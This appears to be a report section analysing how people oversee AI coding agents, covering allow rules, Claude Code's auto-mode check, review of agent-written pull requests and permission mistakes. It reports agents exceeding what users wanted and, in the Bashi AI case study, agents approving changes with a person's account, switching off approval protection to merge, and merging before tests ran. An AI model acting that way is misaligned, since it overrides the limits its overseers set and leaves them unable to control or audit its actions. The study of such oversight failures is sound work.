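Many users see few prompts because they have written allow rules, which let Claude Code run certain kinds of commands without approval. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands. Anthropic also reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as broad because a short program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

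It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one. If they are shares of those who had written a rule, about 24% of all users had a broad one.

Users can also switch off all prompts, and 25% of interactive sessions began with them off. The 97% approval rate covers only the prompts that people see, so users refuse far fewer than 3% of all their agents' actions.

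OpenAI found similar habits among its own staff. A sizable minority allowed every command that began with "python". One settings file always allowed a command that starts another copy of the agent with its safeguards off.

Broad rules look much rarer in files that programmers share publicly. Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026), in *Scanning the Harness*, examined 2,660 public code repositories set up for AI agents and found broad permissions in 67 (2.5%), or 12.6% of those with the relevant kind of settings file. People may keep their broadest rules in private settings. Kapner and colleagues don't assume these rules are mistakes. A broad rule can be reasonable on an isolated machine with nothing valuable on it.

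### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the harm under manual approval with the harm under its automated check, called auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model rated each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action.

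A severity of 7 is roughly equivalent to deleting rows from a company's live database. Unrequested harm at that level or above appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The rate was also higher in manual sessions at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

This comparison involves real work and real damage, unlike the experiment with 1,053 testers, but its percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose serious harm occurs in 63 of every 100,000 sessions in both modes. If the filter flags 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 2,625 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the risk is identical. The filter might flag more harmless sessions in auto mode if, for example, blocked attempts also trigger it. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of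 each kind it flagged, or how many took place.

The grading model may share the automated check's weaknesses. Anthropic found that when the check lets a dangerous action through, it has usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user agreed to. For instance, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the change's history. A grader that made the same mistake would classify the harm as requested and not count it. This would probably lower the auto mode figure more than the manual one, because the harmful actions that get past the check tend to be those that models misclassify as authorised.

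Users also choose their mode, and they may choose manual approval when the work is dangerous. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and verifies each action by hand when working on live systems. If many users do this, there are more opportunities for serious harm in manual sessions than in auto mode, however carefully people check.

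Some of the harm in manual sessions may have come from commands that nobody approved, because broad allow rules still apply in manual mode. Auto mode sets those rules aside, so the comparison may partly be between an automated check and no check.

Auto mode sessions probably contain more actions, since the agent stops less often, and each action is another chance to do harm. This is one likely bias against auto mode, so its check could be safer than the figures suggest, but the comparison can't show how much of the gap the check caused. Anthropic could get a much better estimate by assigning the starting mode at random and counting harm in all sessions, flagged or not.

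### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from a user's message until the agent stops.

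Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the rise in interruptions doesn't show that they watch closely. It may partly reflect users who have switched approval prompts off and now interrupt bad actions they would have refused at a prompt. People who reach 750 sessions are also likely to be those the agent works well for, and they may give it harder tasks.

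Many interruptions are unrelated to catching errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself sorted by cause, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32%. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone.

People seem to supervise agents least on the most complex tasks. Anthropic also examined individual actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

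Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* found a similar pattern in Claude Code records from client companies. It classed supervision as low when a person was active for at most 30% of a turn. Supervision was low in 9% of the shorter turns and 83% of the longest 0.1%. But this measure exaggerates the difference, because ten minutes of careful checking in a 90-minute run would count as low supervision.

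*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is an independent collection of almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who publish logs of their work with coding agents. Claude Code users interrupted 4.5% of turns, but they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of their prompts. They objected in these ways about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code. Programmers therefore seem far more willing to object to results than to commands, perhaps because a program that doesn't work is easier to recognise than a command that will do damage.

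The two studies disagree about how often the agent asks for help. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, whereas Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in only about 3% of turns. The programmers in the Baumann study had volunteered to publish their logs and may not be typical. The two studies may also have classified the agent's questions differently.

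### Reviewing code that agents wrote

Programmers usually submit a finished change as a pull request, a proposal that other people can inspect before someone merges it into the shared code. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular public projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, and a person took part in reviewing only 16%.

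These figures seem to show that people wave agents' code through, but people's own code gets little review either. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, the counts were similar:

| | Written by agents | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 29% | 35% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 41% | 35% |
| A person took part in the review | 30% | 31% |

The content of those reviews differed more. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failed test, compared with 2% of those on pull requests by people. The records also don't capture anyone who read a change carefully and merged it without commenting.

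In five projects covered by *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), someone other than the author approved 35% of agents' pull requests and 53% of people's. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. These differences may reflect stricter reviewing of agents' code or worse code from agents, and neither figure shows how many faults the reviewers caught.

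Baumann and colleagues come closer to measuring the rate of errors that remain, because they scanned code that users had already accepted. The scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines when agents wrote more than 99% of the code, compared with 0.15 when people and agents shared the writing and 0.12 when people wrote it all. Users may have checked the agents' code less, but they may also have given agents different kinds of projects. The scanner can also raise false alarms.

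An approval from a person's account may not come from a person. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines the records of Bashi AI, a London start-up where Manji is the technical lead. From 3 to 16 October 2026, people and agents merged 263 changes into the main version of the product, excluding routine bot updates. Every change had passed the required tests and had an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them (27%), an AI agent had submitted the only valid approval, using Manji's account. Manji had made some of these decisions and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which were which, and an auditor would have seen all 71 as ordinary approvals by the technical lead.

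### Whether to automate approval

Interactive sessions in current versions of Claude Code start in auto mode, which Anthropic built to address approval fatigue. The automated check reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. A fast filter checks each action that the standard rules don't already allow, and a slower model reviews whatever the filter flags.

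In an early test on 10,000 actions by agents at Anthropic, auto mode's check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 10% and 30%. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action, and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

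Users also still set the limits by configuring which systems the check trusts, which actions it blocks and which exceptions it allows. At the robotics company Nuro, Vorwerck reports, engineers forbid the most dangerous commands outright, and a manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. OpenAI describes its equivalent for Codex as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the new reviewer doesn't expand the area where the agent may act freely.

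Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that weak human oversight results from how companies design and deploy agents. To supervise an agent, users have to follow its plan, judge each step as an expert would and anticipate the consequences, using output that is too long and arrives too fast to read. They also get less practice at the work itself, so their ability to judge it declines, as Bainbridge predicted for plant operators.

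Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If companies train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident plans that are easy to skim, and users will then check those plans even less.

They want developers to build agents that make people think at important moments, for example by asking users to record their own view before they see the agent's. They also want employers to schedule breaks, rotate reviewers and have staff regularly do the work without AI.

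The two positions overlap considerably. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend letting agents act freely within set bounds and having machines check whatever doesn't require human judgement. Anthropic wants people to be able to monitor agents and intervene, and opposes only rules that would make them approve every action. The two sides disagree mainly about what happens to people once the routine prompts are gone. Anthropic expects that people will be able to supervise by stepping in when it matters, whereas Mitchell and colleagues expect people with less to do to lose touch with the work and judge the remaining decisions badly.

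The evidence doesn't settle this. Much of the research that Mitchell and colleagues cite on declining skill concerns other uses of AI, such as writing essays, and they don't test their proposed remedies. Clicking through prompts gives programmers little useful practice, so removing the prompts may not reduce their skill much. Anthropic has shown that its check catches more than hurried testers do, but not that users make better decisions when the check handles the routine ones.

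In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed a smaller share of targets when targets were common. This gives some reason to hope that people will miss fewer of the dangerous actions they review if a check passes them only suspicious ones, since dangerous actions will then make up a larger share of what they see. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to measure how often its users catch them in ordinary work, but warn that employers could misuse the results to judge their staff.

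### Mistakes in setting the limits

A mistake in a rule can let through every later action that fits the rule, whereas a person who wrongly approves a prompt lets through only one. For example, if a user lists an online storage area as trusted without realising that it is public, the check may allow the agent to put confidential files there repeatedly.

Anthropic counted the broad allow rules in June, before it made auto mode the default, and users had apparently written many of them to avoid the prompts. The rules are therefore not good evidence that automating approval has shifted human errors to setting limits. Auto mode could reduce the damage from such rules because it ignores the broadest ones.

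However, those rules apply again as soon as the user leaves auto mode, which Anthropic recommends doing for sensitive work. An engineer who switches to manual approval to be careful, but has forgotten an old rule that allows any Python program, will get neither an automated check nor a prompt when the agent runs one.

Rules are also easy to misread. In Claude Code, a rule that permits any use of a common file-search command doesn't extend to using it to delete files or start other programs. Kapner and colleagues' scanner at first included those uses and so classified the rule as a broad permission. A second program, which the researchers had written to audit the scanner, had the same error, and correcting it removed 62 findings. Ordinary users probably misjudge their own rules at least as often.

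The records from Bashi AI show several ways limits can fail. Before October, agents repeatedly switched off the approval requirement, merged a change and switched the requirement back on, once within ten seconds. A script also read the wrong test result and recorded four changes as passing when three had failed and the fourth had not been tested. On 14 October, an agent merged seven pull requests in 58 seconds, six of them before their tests had started. The tests later passed, and the merges broke no rule because the company's protection didn't cover those working copies of the code.

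The agents could switch off the protection because they worked through an account with permission to change it. Giving them that access was a human decision about limits, and it mattered more than any single approval. Manji argues that agents created no new kind of failure but triggered old weaknesses much more often. The study has no comparable period without agents, so it can't show that people made more mistakes in setting limits than before.

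No published study appears to have measured whether such mistakes become more common once a machine takes over approval. Researchers would have to ask users what each rule should allow, test what it actually allows, and compare the error rate before and after the change. Counting broad rules isn't enough, since some are deliberate and safe. Anthropic's rollout of auto mode offered an opportunity for such a study. The company switched individual and team plans to auto mode in August 2026 but initially left it optional for enterprise customers, so people using the same agent had different defaults.
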